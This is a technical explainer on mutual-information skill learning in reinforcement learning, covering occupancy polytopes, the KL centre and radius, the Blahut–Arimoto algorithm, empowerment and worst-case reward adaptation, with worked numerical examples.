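# Mutual-information skills as a starting point for worst-case rewards, and the reward robustness of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

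## Policies, rewards and skills as points in one space

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In the unsupervised, or reward-free, version, the agent first interacts with the environment without any reward, and a person supplies one later. The main argument for this approach is that an agent that already has useful abilities should need less human feedback. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) observed in *Diversity is All You Need* that interacting with an environment often takes almost no resources, while evaluating a reward requires such feedback.

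The reward-free period is often used to learn a set of *skills*. A skill is one policy (a rule for acting) from a learned set, and a code z selects it. Training makes the skills different enough that an observer who sees only the states the agent visits can guess the code. Although this training involves no task, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average behaviour of the skills is the best starting point against a worst-case reward, under an idealised model of adaptation. They also proved that, for many rewards, the best policy is not among the skills. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains with a reward and adds a bonus for random action choices, has a different kind of guarantee, about rewards that change after training.

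Comparing these results requires a common space for policies, rewards and skills. This is the space of probability distributions over states, in which a policy is represented by the distribution of the states it visits.

### Occupancy, return and regret

The standard model of an environment is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $p_0(s)$ over starting states, and a transition rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. It also has a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The geometry below applies to finitely many states and actions, and to rewards $r(s)$ that depend only on the state. Eysenbach and colleagues note that it also covers rewards that depend on actions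 if the state includes the previous action.

The *discounted state occupancy* of a policy is its discounted share of time in each state:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}P^{\pi}_{t}(s)$$

Here $P^{\pi}_{t}(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one, so an occupancy is a probability distribution. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent interpretation that is easier to picture. If the run ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the occupancy is the distribution of the agent's state when the run ends.

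For example, an agent starts in room X, the only other room is Y, and $\gamma = 0.5$. A policy that never moves has occupancy (1, 0). A policy that moves to Y immediately and stays there is in X only at step 0, which has weight 0.5, so its occupancy is (0.5, 0.5).

The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards. Multiplied by the same factor $1-\gamma$, it becomes an average of the reward under the occupancy:

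$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r(s_t)\Big] = \sum_{s}\rho^{\pi}(s)\,r(s)$$

If the reward is 1 in Y and 0 in X, the walking policy's discounted return is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which sums to 1. Half of that is 0.5, which equals its occupancy of Y. The right-hand side is an inner product, which multiplies the occupancy and reward vectors entry by entry and adds the results. A policy's return under a state-based reward therefore depends only on its occupancy, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same return under every such reward, even if they choose quite different actions.

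*Regret* is the best achievable return for a reward minus the agent's return. When the reward is on room Y, the policy that never moves has a regret of 0.5.

Most of the numbers from here on come from a still simpler environment. The agent makes a single choice among three actions, lands in state A, B or C, and stays there for good. The actions differ in where they tend to lead:

| Action | A | B | C |
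|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| a3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

Occupancy here is counted from the state reached after the first action, so each row of the table is the occupancy of the policy that always takes that action. Ji and colleagues use the same convention for their one-step examples. Including the start state would put a mass of $1-\gamma$ on it under every policy and multiply each row by $\gamma$. Differences in return would also be multiplied by $\gamma$, so no ranking would change. If the reward is 1 in A and 0 in the other states, the three actions return 0.8, 0.1 and 0.35, so the regret is 0.7 for a2 and 0.45 for a3.

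### The skill-learning objective

To say how far apart two skills are, this literature mostly uses the *KL divergence*, the expected log ratio of one distribution to another:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how strongly, on average, a state drawn from $p$ is evidence for $p$ over $q$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. For example, the divergence from a1 to a2 is $0.7\ln 8$, or about 1.46 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite when $p$ gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under $q$. It is not an ordinary distance because it is not symmetric. For instance, $D(a1\,\|\,a3)$ is about 0.426 and $D(a3\,\|\,a1)$ is about 0.479.

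Now let a code $z$ with distribution $p(z)$ select a skill, write $\rho(s \mid z)$ for the occupancy of that skill, and write $\rho(s)$ for the average over codes. The *mutual information* between code and state is the average divergence of the skills from their own average:

$$I(s;z) = \sum_{z} p(z)\, D\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)$$

If a1 and a2 each have probability one half, their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Each lies 0.310 nats from that average, so the mutual information is 0.310 nats. With two equally likely codes, it can be at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and it reaches that maximum only if the two skills never visit the same state. Mutual information also equals the overall entropy of the states minus the entropy within a skill, here 0.949 − 0.639. Entropy measures spread, so the objective favours skills that together cover many states while each stays predictable.

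*Mutual-information skill learning* (MISL) is reward-free training that maximises this number. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, applied it to options, which are policies with a special action that ends them, and measured the information between the option and the state in which it ends. In their motivating example, one option always ends in a state $s_1$ and two others always end in $s_2$, so the agent has only two distinct outcomes to choose from. The maximum mutual information is therefore ln 2, not ln 3. The agent reaches it by picking the first option half the time and splitting the other half between the two duplicates in any proportion.

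Computing $\rho(s)$ is hard in a large environment, so Gregor and colleagues rewrote the expression in terms of how well the option can be inferred from the final state. They trained a second network, $q$, to infer it. Any $q$, however inaccurate, gives a lower bound on the true mutual information, and training $q$ and the policies together raises the bound. In a grid world where noise pushed the agent in a random direction with probability 0.2 after each step, they trained 30 options this way, and each learned to head for its own small patch of the grid.

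The method of Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, known by the initials DIAYN, made the guess from every state along the way instead of the last one only. At the start of an episode the algorithm draws a code and keeps it to the end. In each state the agent receives the pseudo-reward

$$\ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

while the guesser, which they call a discriminator, trains on the visited states. With ten equally likely skills, a state from which the discriminator assigns the true code a probability of 0.9 pays about 2.2, and a state that leaves it at chance pays zero. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can without becoming unrecognisable. That term does not appear in the 2021 analysis, which concerns $I(s;z)$ alone. The objective has stayed in use: *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) still trains its skills by maximising $I(s;z)$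 in a Markov decision process without a reward, in the form of total state entropy minus entropy within a skill.

An actual skill learner has two moving parts, the network weights $\theta$ and the distribution over the input code, and they interact. Eysenbach and colleagues removed the interaction by redefining the code. They bundle the weights and the input into one object, $z = (\theta, z_{\text{input}})$, so that each value of $z$ is a complete policy, and let $z$ range over all policies. There is then nothing to learn about $\rho(s \mid z)$, because the environment fixes it. The only thing left to choose is $p(z)$:

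$$\max_{p(z)} I(s;z)$$

Learning in this model means assigning probabilities to a set that already contains every possible policy. Almost every policy gets zero, and the few that don't are "the skills". A real network corresponds to the special case where all the probability is on one setting of $\theta$. In the three-action example, weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 on a1, a2 and a3 score 0.310, and equal weights score 0.237.

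The simplification makes the mathematics much easier. Ji and colleagues recall the standard result that mutual information is concave in the code distribution when the occupancies are fixed, and convex in the occupancies when the code distribution is fixed. Any local maximum over code distributions is therefore global, but a local maximum over occupancies may not be. To gain this simplicity, the model assumes that every policy is available and that skills need not share parameters. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that practical implementations are less expressive than this.

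DIAYN fits the model, at least approximately, even though it holds the code distribution $p(z)$ uniform instead of choosing it. It does so because Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues found, on a simulated running robot, that the learned distribution in variational intrinsic control soon sampled only a handful of skills, which left the rest without any training signal. With uniform codes, the network can still give a behaviour more weight by sending several codes to it. Ji and colleagues prove that with a continuous code this relabelling can reproduce any distribution over skills, so fixing the uniform one loses nothing. With $n$ discrete codes the weights come only in multiples of $1/n$, so the match to the model is approximate. The relabelling also means that evenly spread input codes do not ensure diverse policies. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Task Adaptation from Skills*,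 using the same abstract model, in which the network parameters $\theta$ are part of $z$.

### The occupancy polytope

The catalogue of policies has a definite shape. Not every distribution over states is available to the agent. In the three-action example no policy can put more than 0.8 on A, or more than 0.3 on C. The general rule is easiest to write for occupancies $\rho(s,a)$ that record the state together with the action the agent takes in it. Such a table of numbers is achievable exactly if no entry is negative and every state $s'$ satisfies

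$$\sum_{a'}\rho(s',a') = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a)$$

This is a conservation law in which the total time the agent spends in $s'$ equals the time that comes from starting there plus the discounted flow into it. In the two-room example, the walking policy has 0.5 on "leave X" and 0.5 on "stay in Y", and the condition for Y is 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5). Adding the equations over all states makes the entries sum to one, so no separate condition is needed. If a table satisfies these conditions, dividing gives a policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a)/\rho(s)$, in every state the agent visits.

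These are finitely many linear conditions on a bounded set, so the solutions form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Summing over actions projects it onto the states, which gives another polytope. This *occupancy polytope* is the set of all state occupancies that some policy can achieve, and its corners are called *vertices*.

Any weighted average of two achievable occupancies is achievable. The quickest way to see this uses a coin. At the start of the episode, pick policy $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, and follow the chosen one to the end. The resulting occupancy is $\lambda\rho_1 + (1-\lambda)\rho_2$ by construction. An agent that does this has to remember the toss, though, and an ordinary policy looks only at the current state. Eysenbach and colleagues give the formula for a memoryless policy with the same occupancy:

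$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid s) = \lambda(s)\,\pi_1(a \mid s) + \big(1-\lambda(s)\big)\,\pi_2(a \mid s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \frac{\lambda\rho_1(s)}{\lambda\rho_1(s) + (1-\lambda)\rho_2(s)}$$

The weight $\lambda(s)$ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the coin chose $\pi_1$ given that the agent is in $s$. In the two-room example with a fair coin, the target is the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which is (0.75, 0.25). The policy that never moves accounts for two thirds of the time in X, so the memoryless policy stays in X with probability 2/3 and leaves with probability 1/3. Its occupancy of X is 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.75, which matches the target. Mixing the two policies equally in every state gives an occupancy of 0.667 instead, because equal weights don't account for the different amounts of time the policies spend in X.

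Repeating the construction extends it to averages of any number of policies. A vertex is an achievable point that is not an average of other achievable points, and the polytope is the set of all averages of its vertices. In the three-action example, a policy assigns probabilities to a1, a2 and a3, so the polytope is a triangle with one corner for each action, inside the larger triangle of all distributions over A, B and C. Yang and colleagues' counterexample is similar, with actions that lead to the distributions (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) from every state.

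### Rewards and vertices

A state-based reward is also a vector with one entry per state, so we can draw it as an arrow in the same picture. A policy's return is the inner product of its occupancy with this vector, so maximising the return means going as far in the arrow's direction as the polytope allows. Any achievable occupancy is a weighted average of the polytope's vertices, and its return is the same weighted average of their returns. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so every state-based reward has an optimal policy at a vertex.

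More than one policy can be optimal for the same reward. If A and B each have reward 1 and C has reward 0, a1 and a2 both have a return of 0.9, and so does every mixture of them, so the whole edge between the two is optimal. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes all returns by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

Conversely, for every vertex there is a reward under which it is strictly better than all other points in the polytope. Because a vertex is not an average of other points in the polytope, a flat surface can touch the polytope only at that corner, and the vector perpendicular to the surface is the reward. Without strictness the claim would be trivial, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the strict version as its definition of a vertex.

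Action a3 is the only optimal action for some rewards, although its row in the table looks like a vague compromise between a1 and a2, and someone picking two or three distinctive behaviours by eye might well drop it. With a reward of 1 in state C and 0 in the others, a1 and a2 return 0.1 each, and a3 returns 0.3. A policy that takes a3 with probability $p$ returns $0.1 + 0.2p$, so always taking a3 is the only optimum, and an agent with only a1 and a2 has a regret of 0.2 however it mixes them. If the reward stays at 1 in C and 0 in B but rises in A, a3 remains optimal until the reward in A reaches 4/9, where a1 returns the same amount. More generally, each vertex is optimal for a cone of rewards around its own arrow.

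Every vertex is the occupancy of at least one deterministic policy, which takes a single action in each state. Whether every deterministic policy sits at a vertex depends on whether the occupancy records actions as well as states. *Robust Reward Design* proves that every one does, which is right for occupancies over state–action pairs. For occupancies over states alone, Eysenbach and colleagues note that some deterministic policies are not at vertices, because the projection from state–action pairs to states can send a vertex of the state–action polytope to the inside of the state polytope. Suppose the example had a fourth action that led to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Always taking it would be a deterministic policy, but mixing half a3 with a quarter each of a1 and a2 gives the same occupancy, so no reward based only on states would make the fourth action strictly best. Searching through all deterministic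 policies, as textbooks suggest one may, can therefore waste effort when rewards depend only on states.

### The vertex discovery problem

For any reward, an agent with one policy at every vertex would only have to find out which of its policies earned the most. Eysenbach and colleagues made learning such a set of policies a goal for training without a reward. Their *vertex discovery problem* is to find, in an environment without a reward, the smallest set of policies that puts at least one policy at each vertex of the occupancy polytope. For the three-action example, the answer is a1, a2 and a3. They knew of no tractable algorithm that solved the problem exactly, and they treat mutual-information skill learning as an efficient approximation that in general leaves out some vertices.

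The obstacle is the number of vertices, which can be as high as $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. Even on the small $5 \times 5$ grid with five actions that Ji and colleagues used in experiments, the bound is $5^{25}$, roughly $3 \times 10^{17}$. They sampled vertices instead of listing them all. For each starting cell, they drew 500 random rewards and solved for the optimal occupancy under each, which is almost surely a vertex. This finds at most 500 vertices per starting cell, and they acknowledge that the set is generally incomplete.

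Two later papers do claim exact solutions. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, by Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), starts from *successor features*, the expected discounted sums of the features the reward is built from. If there is one feature per state, marking whether the agent is there, a policy's successor features are its occupancy divided by $1-\gamma$, and its value is again an inner product with the reward weights. Their algorithm, SFOLS, chooses which rewards to train on next until its policies include an optimal one for every possible weighting. They designed it for transfer between tasks and show in an appendix that it also solves the vertex discovery problem.

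Yang and colleagues accept that SFOLS reaches every vertex but dispute that it does so with the smallest set. The set SFOLS targets can include any policy that is optimal for some weighting, even if it ties with others. In the triangle, the midpoint of a1 and a2 qualifies because it is optimal when A and B give the same reward and C gives none. An agent could therefore train more policies than there are vertices.

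Their own algorithm, PWSEP, avoids this by using the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, given a distance between states. PWSEP first learns a policy as far as possible from a random one. Each later round looks for the policy whose occupancy is farthest from every mixture of the policies already found. A vertex not yet in the set cannot be a mixture of the others, so its distance is positive. A point that is not a vertex cannot be farther away than the farthest of the vertices it averages. Each round therefore finds a new vertex (ties need a small extra step), and the list is complete when the largest remaining distance is zero. The number of rounds equals the number of vertices.

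So the problem has a solution in principle, but that last equality limits its use, because each round trains a policy from scratch and the number of vertices can grow exponentially with the number of states. The guarantee also assumes that each round finds the true maximum. In a maze test by Yang and colleagues, the last policy PWSEP learned moved away from the others but missed a branch that none of them had reached. Yang and colleagues attributed this to a possible local optimum.

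## Why maximising mutual information finds a centre

Maximising mutual information finds a behaviour that is close to all the others, even though it pushes skills away from one another. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the same process also pulls the skills' average towards whichever policy lies farthest from that average.

If a1 and a2 from the three-action example have weights 0.9 and 0.1, their average is (0.73, 0.17, 0.1). Action a1 lies only 0.02 nats from the average, a2 lies 1.04 nats from it, and the mutual information is 0.122 nats. Mutual information is the average divergence of the skills from their mean, so moving weight to the more distant skill, a2, raises it. The extra weight also moves the average towards a2. At equal weights, the mutual information reaches 0.310 nats, and the larger divergence has fallen from 1.04 to 0.310 nats.

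### The capacity identity

The two numbers agree at the end of that process for a general reason. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the occupancy polytope, and let $q$ be any distribution over states. Then

$$\max_{p(z)} I(s;z) = \min_{q}\,\max_{\rho\in\mathcal{P}} D(\rho\,\|\,q)$$

On the right, the inner maximum is the divergence of the farthest achievable occupancy from $q$. The $q$ that minimises this divergence is the *KL centre* of the polytope, and the minimum is the *KL radius*. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to a facility location problem, such as placing a depot so that the most distant customer is as near as possible.

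The proof needs one piece of algebra. Write $\rho_z$ for the occupancy of skill $z$ and $\bar\rho$ for the average over skills. For any $q$,

$$\sum_z p(z)\,D(\rho_z\,\|\,q) = I(s;z) + D(\bar\rho\,\|\,q)$$

To check this, we can split $\ln(\rho_z/q)$ into $\ln(\rho_z/\bar\rho) + \ln(\bar\rho/q)$ and average each part. The first gives the mutual information and the second gives $D(\bar\rho\,\|\,q)$. For example, with equal weights on a1 and a2 and a uniform $q$, each skill lies 0.460 nats from $q$, which is 0.310 nats of mutual information plus the 0.150 nats between the skills' average and $q$. Since $D(\bar\rho\,\|\,q)$ is never negative and is zero when $q = \bar\rho$, the average of the skills is the point with the smallest average divergence from them.

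The left side of the identity cannot exceed the right, because for any weights and any $q$, the mutual information is at most the average divergence from $q$, which is at most the largest divergence from $q$.

For the other direction, take weights that maximise the information. Call the maximum $C$ and the resulting average $q^*$. (Such weights exist because replacing a skill with the vertices it averages never lowers the information, and there are only finitely many vertices.) Now give a small weight $\varepsilon$ to any achievable occupancy $\rho$ and scale the other weights down by $1-\varepsilon$. The average moves to $q_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)q^* + \varepsilon\rho$, and the information becomes

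$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_z p(z)\,D(\rho_z\,\|\,q_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,D(\rho\,\|\,q_\varepsilon)$$

The sum is at least $C$ by the algebraic fact above, and the whole expression is at most $C$ because $C$ is the maximum. Both can hold only if $D(\rho\,\|\,q_\varepsilon) \le C$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, $q_\varepsilon$ approaches $q^*$, so $D(\rho\,\|\,q^*) \le C$. This holds for every achievable occupancy, so the whole polytope lies within $C$ of $q^*$, and the right side cannot exceed the left.

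Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, reach the same result through a game. One player chooses the weights, the other chooses $q$, and the payoff is the average divergence of the skills from $q$. The payoff is linear in the weights and convex in $q$, so by a standard minimax theorem the order of play makes no difference. If the weights are chosen first, the best reply is the average of the skills, and the payoff is the mutual information. If $q$ is chosen first, the best reply is to put all the weight on the farthest policy. The theorem needs finite payoffs, so they first mix a little of the uniform distribution into $q$ and then let its share go to zero.

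### Universal coding and channel capacity

The identity predates skill learning and comes from universal coding, the design of compression codes for data from an unknown source. An ideal code for a distribution $q$ encodes the symbol $s$ in $-\ln q(s)$ nats. If the symbols come from $\rho$ instead, the code is longer on average than the best code for $\rho$ by $D(\rho\,\|\,q)$, which coding theorists call the *redundancy*.

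Suppose we must record the agent's final state without knowing whether it took a1, a2 or a3. If the agent took a2, a code built for a1 uses an average of 1.46 nats more per record than a code built for a2. A code that treats the three states as equally likely wastes at most 0.460 nats per record, whichever action the agent took. A code built for state probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) wastes at most 0.310 nats, the lowest maximum any code can achieve.

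Coding theorists had already connected capacity to the *maximin* redundancy, in which the source's weights are fixed before the code. According to *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets*, Gallager later showed that this is essentially equal to the *minimax* redundancy, in which the code is fixed first. Eysenbach and colleagues take the identity from a textbook by Cover and Thomas, which bases it on Gallager and Ryabko, and they date both works to 1979. Gallager's manuscript seems to be older, since *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) lists it as unpublished and dates it to September 1976. Ryabko's paper was about coding a source whose symbol probabilities are unknown but have a known order.

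Optimising for the worst case is less vulnerable to a single strange source here than it might seem. By the algebraic fact above, any other $q$ has an average divergence of at least $C$ from the optimal skills, so no code beats the minimax code even on average over them. Merhav and Feder proved a stronger version. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) explains that their result implies the minimax code is also close to the best for most other sources in the family.

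The left side of the identity is a *channel capacity*, Shannon's measure of the most information a noisy channel can carry per use. The skill code is the message, the environment is the channel, and the visited state is the received signal. If the two possible messages are a1 and a2, state C gives the receiver no information about which was sent, because both actions lead there with probability 0.1. From state A or B, the receiver can infer the right action eight times out of nine. The capacity is 0.310 nats, or about 0.45 bits. With $n$ states the capacity is at most $\ln n$, because even the uniform distribution is within $\ln n of every distribution over the states.

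### What the optimum looks like

Several properties of the optimal skills follow from the identity. Eysenbach and colleagues stated two of them in 2021, that every skill in use lies at a vertex and that all skills in use are equally far from the average. Their one-sentence argument for vertices was that moving a skill's weight from an interior point to a vertex would increase the information. This argument is incomplete, because an interior point is an average of several vertices, and moving all its weight to the wrong one can lower the information. Ji and colleagues give a stricter proof, which also covers continuous state spaces where the capacity is finite.

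The proof begins with distance. No occupancy lies farther than $C$ from $q^*$, and the weighted average of the skills' divergences from $q^*$ is exactly $C$. An average can equal its upper limit only if every term with positive weight equals it too, so every skill in use lies at the full radius. (With a continuous code, this means almost every skill, since codes with a total probability of zero do not affect the average.)

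The centre is also unique. Suppose a distribution $q$ has the same radius. The average divergence of the skills from $q$ is then at most $C$, but it also equals $C + D(q^*\,\|\,q)$, so $D(q^*\,\|\,q)$ is zero and $q$ is $q^*$. The skills' weights need not be unique, but every optimal weighting gives the same average distribution, $q^*$.

The proof that skills lie at vertices uses the strict convexity of KL divergence in its first argument. If a skill were a mixture of two different achievable occupancies, its divergence from $q^*$ would be strictly smaller than the weighted average of theirs. Neither of theirs exceeds $C$, so the skill's divergence would be less than $C$, which contradicts the equal-distance property.

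Two properties of $q^*$ matter for its use as a starting point. Some policy can always produce $q^*$ because it is an average of skills, even though the identity allows $q$ to be any distribution, including ones that no policy can produce. $q^*$ also gives positive probability to every state that any policy can reach, because the radius is finite.

The same conditions make it easy to check a proposed solution. If every skill in use lies at the same divergence from the average, and every other policy lies no farther away, the weights are optimal. In the three-action example, symmetry suggests weights of (1/2, 1/2, 0), with an average of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The divergences from this average are

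$$D(a1\,\|\,q^*) = D(a2\,\|\,q^*) = 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.45} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.45} \approx 0.310$$

$$D(a3\,\|\,q^*) = 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.35}{0.45} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.154$$

The first two are equal and the third is smaller, so the check succeeds. The centre is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the radius is about 0.310 nats, and a3 gets no weight. Giving a3 a small weight would lower the information by about 0.156 nats per unit of weight, even though a3 is a vertex.

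The same three rows appear as an example in *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* by Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues (2020), who compare them to an obtuse triangle. The smallest circle around an obtuse triangle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third corner lies inside. If a3 led to (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) instead, the triangle would be "acute" and the circle would touch all three corners. The optimal weights would be about (0.431, 0.431, 0.138), and the radius would grow to about 0.323 nats. The switch between the two cases happens near (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which corresponds to a right triangle.

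The circle is only an analogy, because the KL centre need not be halfway between two skills. In the two-room example, the polytope is the line from (1, 0), for staying, to (0.5, 0.5), for walking. The midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), lies 0.288 nats from staying but only 0.144 from walking. The centre is (0.8, 0.2), which lies 0.223 nats from both. The optimal weights are therefore 3/5 on staying and 2/5 on walking.

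### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Without a symmetry to exploit, finding the weights takes computation. Arimoto and Blahut independently published the same algorithm for it in 1972. It works on a fixed list of policies whose occupancies are known:

1. Start with a positive weight on every policy, usually the same for all.
2. Compute the weighted average of the occupancies.
3. Compute the divergence of each policy from that average.
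4. Multiply each weight by $e$ raised to the policy's divergence, then divide all the weights by their sum.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the largest divergence is close enough to the mutual information.

Step 4 gives more weight to policies far from the average, which moves the average towards them. The stopping rule follows from the identity. The capacity is always at least the mutual information of the current weights and at most the largest divergence from the current average.

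For the three-action example, the first rounds look like this:

| Round | Weights on a1, a2, a3 | Divergence of a1 and a2 | Divergence of a3 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.328 | 0.054 | 0.237 |
| 1 | 0.362, 0.362, 0.275 | 0.323 | 0.066 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.386, 0.386, 0.227 | 0.319 | 0.078 | 0.264 |
| Limit | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.310 | 0.154 | 0.310 |

The weight on a3 never reaches zero, but it shrinks exponentially, because each round near the optimum multiplies it by about $e^{0.154-0.310}$, or 0.855. If a3 lay exactly at the radius, this factor would approach 1 and the weight would shrink much more slowly. Nakagawa and colleagues identify such policies, which lie at the radius but have no weight at the optimum, as the cause of slow convergence. The error in the weights can then fall only in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ rounds.

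Arimoto's guarantee holds in every case. With equal starting weights on $m$ policies, the error in the estimated capacity after $N$ rounds is at most $(\ln m - H)/N$, where $H$ is the entropy of the optimal weights. For the three actions, this bound is $0.405/N$. Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, proves a faster rate for reaching a fixed small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The number of rounds grows only as $\log(\log(m)/\varepsilon)$, and each round takes on the order of $mn$ operations for $n$ states. This is compatible with the slow cases, which concern the approach to the exact optimum.

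Listing the policies is harder, because there can be exponentially many vertices. In their grid experiments, Ji and colleagues ran the algorithm on a sample of the vertices, with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and at most 50,000 rounds. Leaving vertices out can only lower the capacity, so their figures are lower bounds, however precisely the algorithm solves for the weights.

### Potential and effective empowerment

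So far the starting distribution has been fixed. Ji and colleagues let it vary and ask which states give an agent the most influence over its future. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment*, which measures this influence as a channel capacity. The channel's input is a sequence of $H$ actions chosen in advance, and its output is the state after $H$ steps. In a deterministic environment, its capacity is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly $H$ steps.

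Ji and colleagues replace the action sequences with skills, which can react to what happens on the way. They also replace the fixed number of steps with a run of random length, so that the final state has the skill's occupancy as its distribution. *Potential empowerment* is the most information that any set of skills, with any weights, can send from a starting state $s_0$ to that final state. Their Theorem 4.1 says that it equals the KL radius of $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$, the polytope of occupancies reachable from $s_0$:

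$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\,\max_{\rho\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D(\rho\,\|\,q)$$

This applies the capacity identity to one starting state at a time, which lets us compare states. Suppose the door between the two rooms locks behind the agent. From room X the agent can stay or leave, and the radius is 0.223 nats. From room Y it can only stay, so the polytope is a single point and the radius is zero.

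They also explain the measure in terms of time. Suppose an agent in the three-action example keeps restarting until it lands in A. It needs 1/0.45, or about 2.2, attempts on average if it picks a1 or a2 at random each time, and 1.25 if it always picks a1. Potential empowerment is the logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second, averaged over the skills and the states they reach, with the skills and their weights chosen to maximise it. It is high where committing to a skill saves a lot of time, for example at a doorway between two regions.

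Small grid experiments fit this description. In an $8 \times 8$ grid with a wall and an opening in its corner, empowerment was highest in the middle of each side when $\gamma$ was 0.5, and at the opening when $\gamma$ was 0.95. Ji and colleagues trained a policy with potential empowerment as its reward in a $5 \times 5$ grid with a key that opened up extra cells. The policy fetched the key first and then moved to the middle of the grid. The most central state in this sense was therefore the middle cell with the key, even though it has the same physical location as the middle cell without the key.

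*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from a given state when the codes are uniformly distributed. MISL essentially maximises this quantity, usually from a fixed starting state. Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment possible from a state, so it depends on the state and not on which skills are chosen. In the three-action example, using a1 and a2 equally reaches the potential empowerment of 0.310 nats, and using all three actions equally falls short of it. Three codes that all select a1 have an effective empowerment of zero.

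Maximising potential empowerment leads to different behaviour from maximising effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises potential empowerment goes to the top and stays there, because many routes are open from it. Skills that maximise effective empowerment from the top each take a different route down. Existing MISL methods learn these routes but do not direct the agent to the top. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous environments.

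Even at a fixed start, a skill learner can fall short of the capacity if it draws uniformly from a finite set of codes. Ji and colleagues prove this using a channel with the same numbers as the two-room example. Two equally likely codes, one for staying and one for walking, achieve 0.216 nats instead of 0.223. Five equally likely codes, three for staying and two for walking, would close the gap. The loss of information with two codes is small, but the average moves more noticeably, from the centre (0.8, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.25), so the farthest policy lies 0.288 nats away instead of 0.223.

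## The best starting point against a worst-case reward

An agent that starts at the KL centre is never farther than the KL radius from any behaviour that could be optimal for some reward. Theorem 4.1 of Eysenbach and colleagues shows that the KL centre is the best starting occupancy when an agent must choose one before an adversary picks the reward. This result depends on exactly how adaptation is penalised.

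### The game

The game has three moves:

1. The learner fixes an *initialization* $q$, the occupancy from which it will adapt. Some policy must be able to produce it.
2. The adversary, knowing $q$, picks a reward $r$. It may assign any real number to each state.
3. The learner, knowing $r$, moves to an adapted occupancy $\rho$, which must also be achievable. It pays its regret under $r$ plus the KL divergence $D(\rho\,\|\,q)$.

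The learner makes the last move as cheaply as it can, so it pays

$$J(q,r) = \min_{\rho\in\mathcal{P}}\Big[\max_{\rho^+\in\mathcal{P}}\langle\rho^+,r\rangle - \langle\rho,r\rangle + D(\rho\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

Here $\langle\rho,r\rangle$ is the inner product of occupancy and reward, which is the return, and $\rho^+$ is an optimal occupancy for $r$. Eysenbach and colleagues call $J$ the *adaptation objective*. Their theorem is

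$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\,\max_{r}\,J(q,r) = \max_{p(z)} I(s;z)$$

and the minimising $q$ is the average occupancy of the mutual-information skills, $q^*$. In the three-action example, $q^*$ is the equal mixture of a1 and a2, and the value of the game is 0.310.

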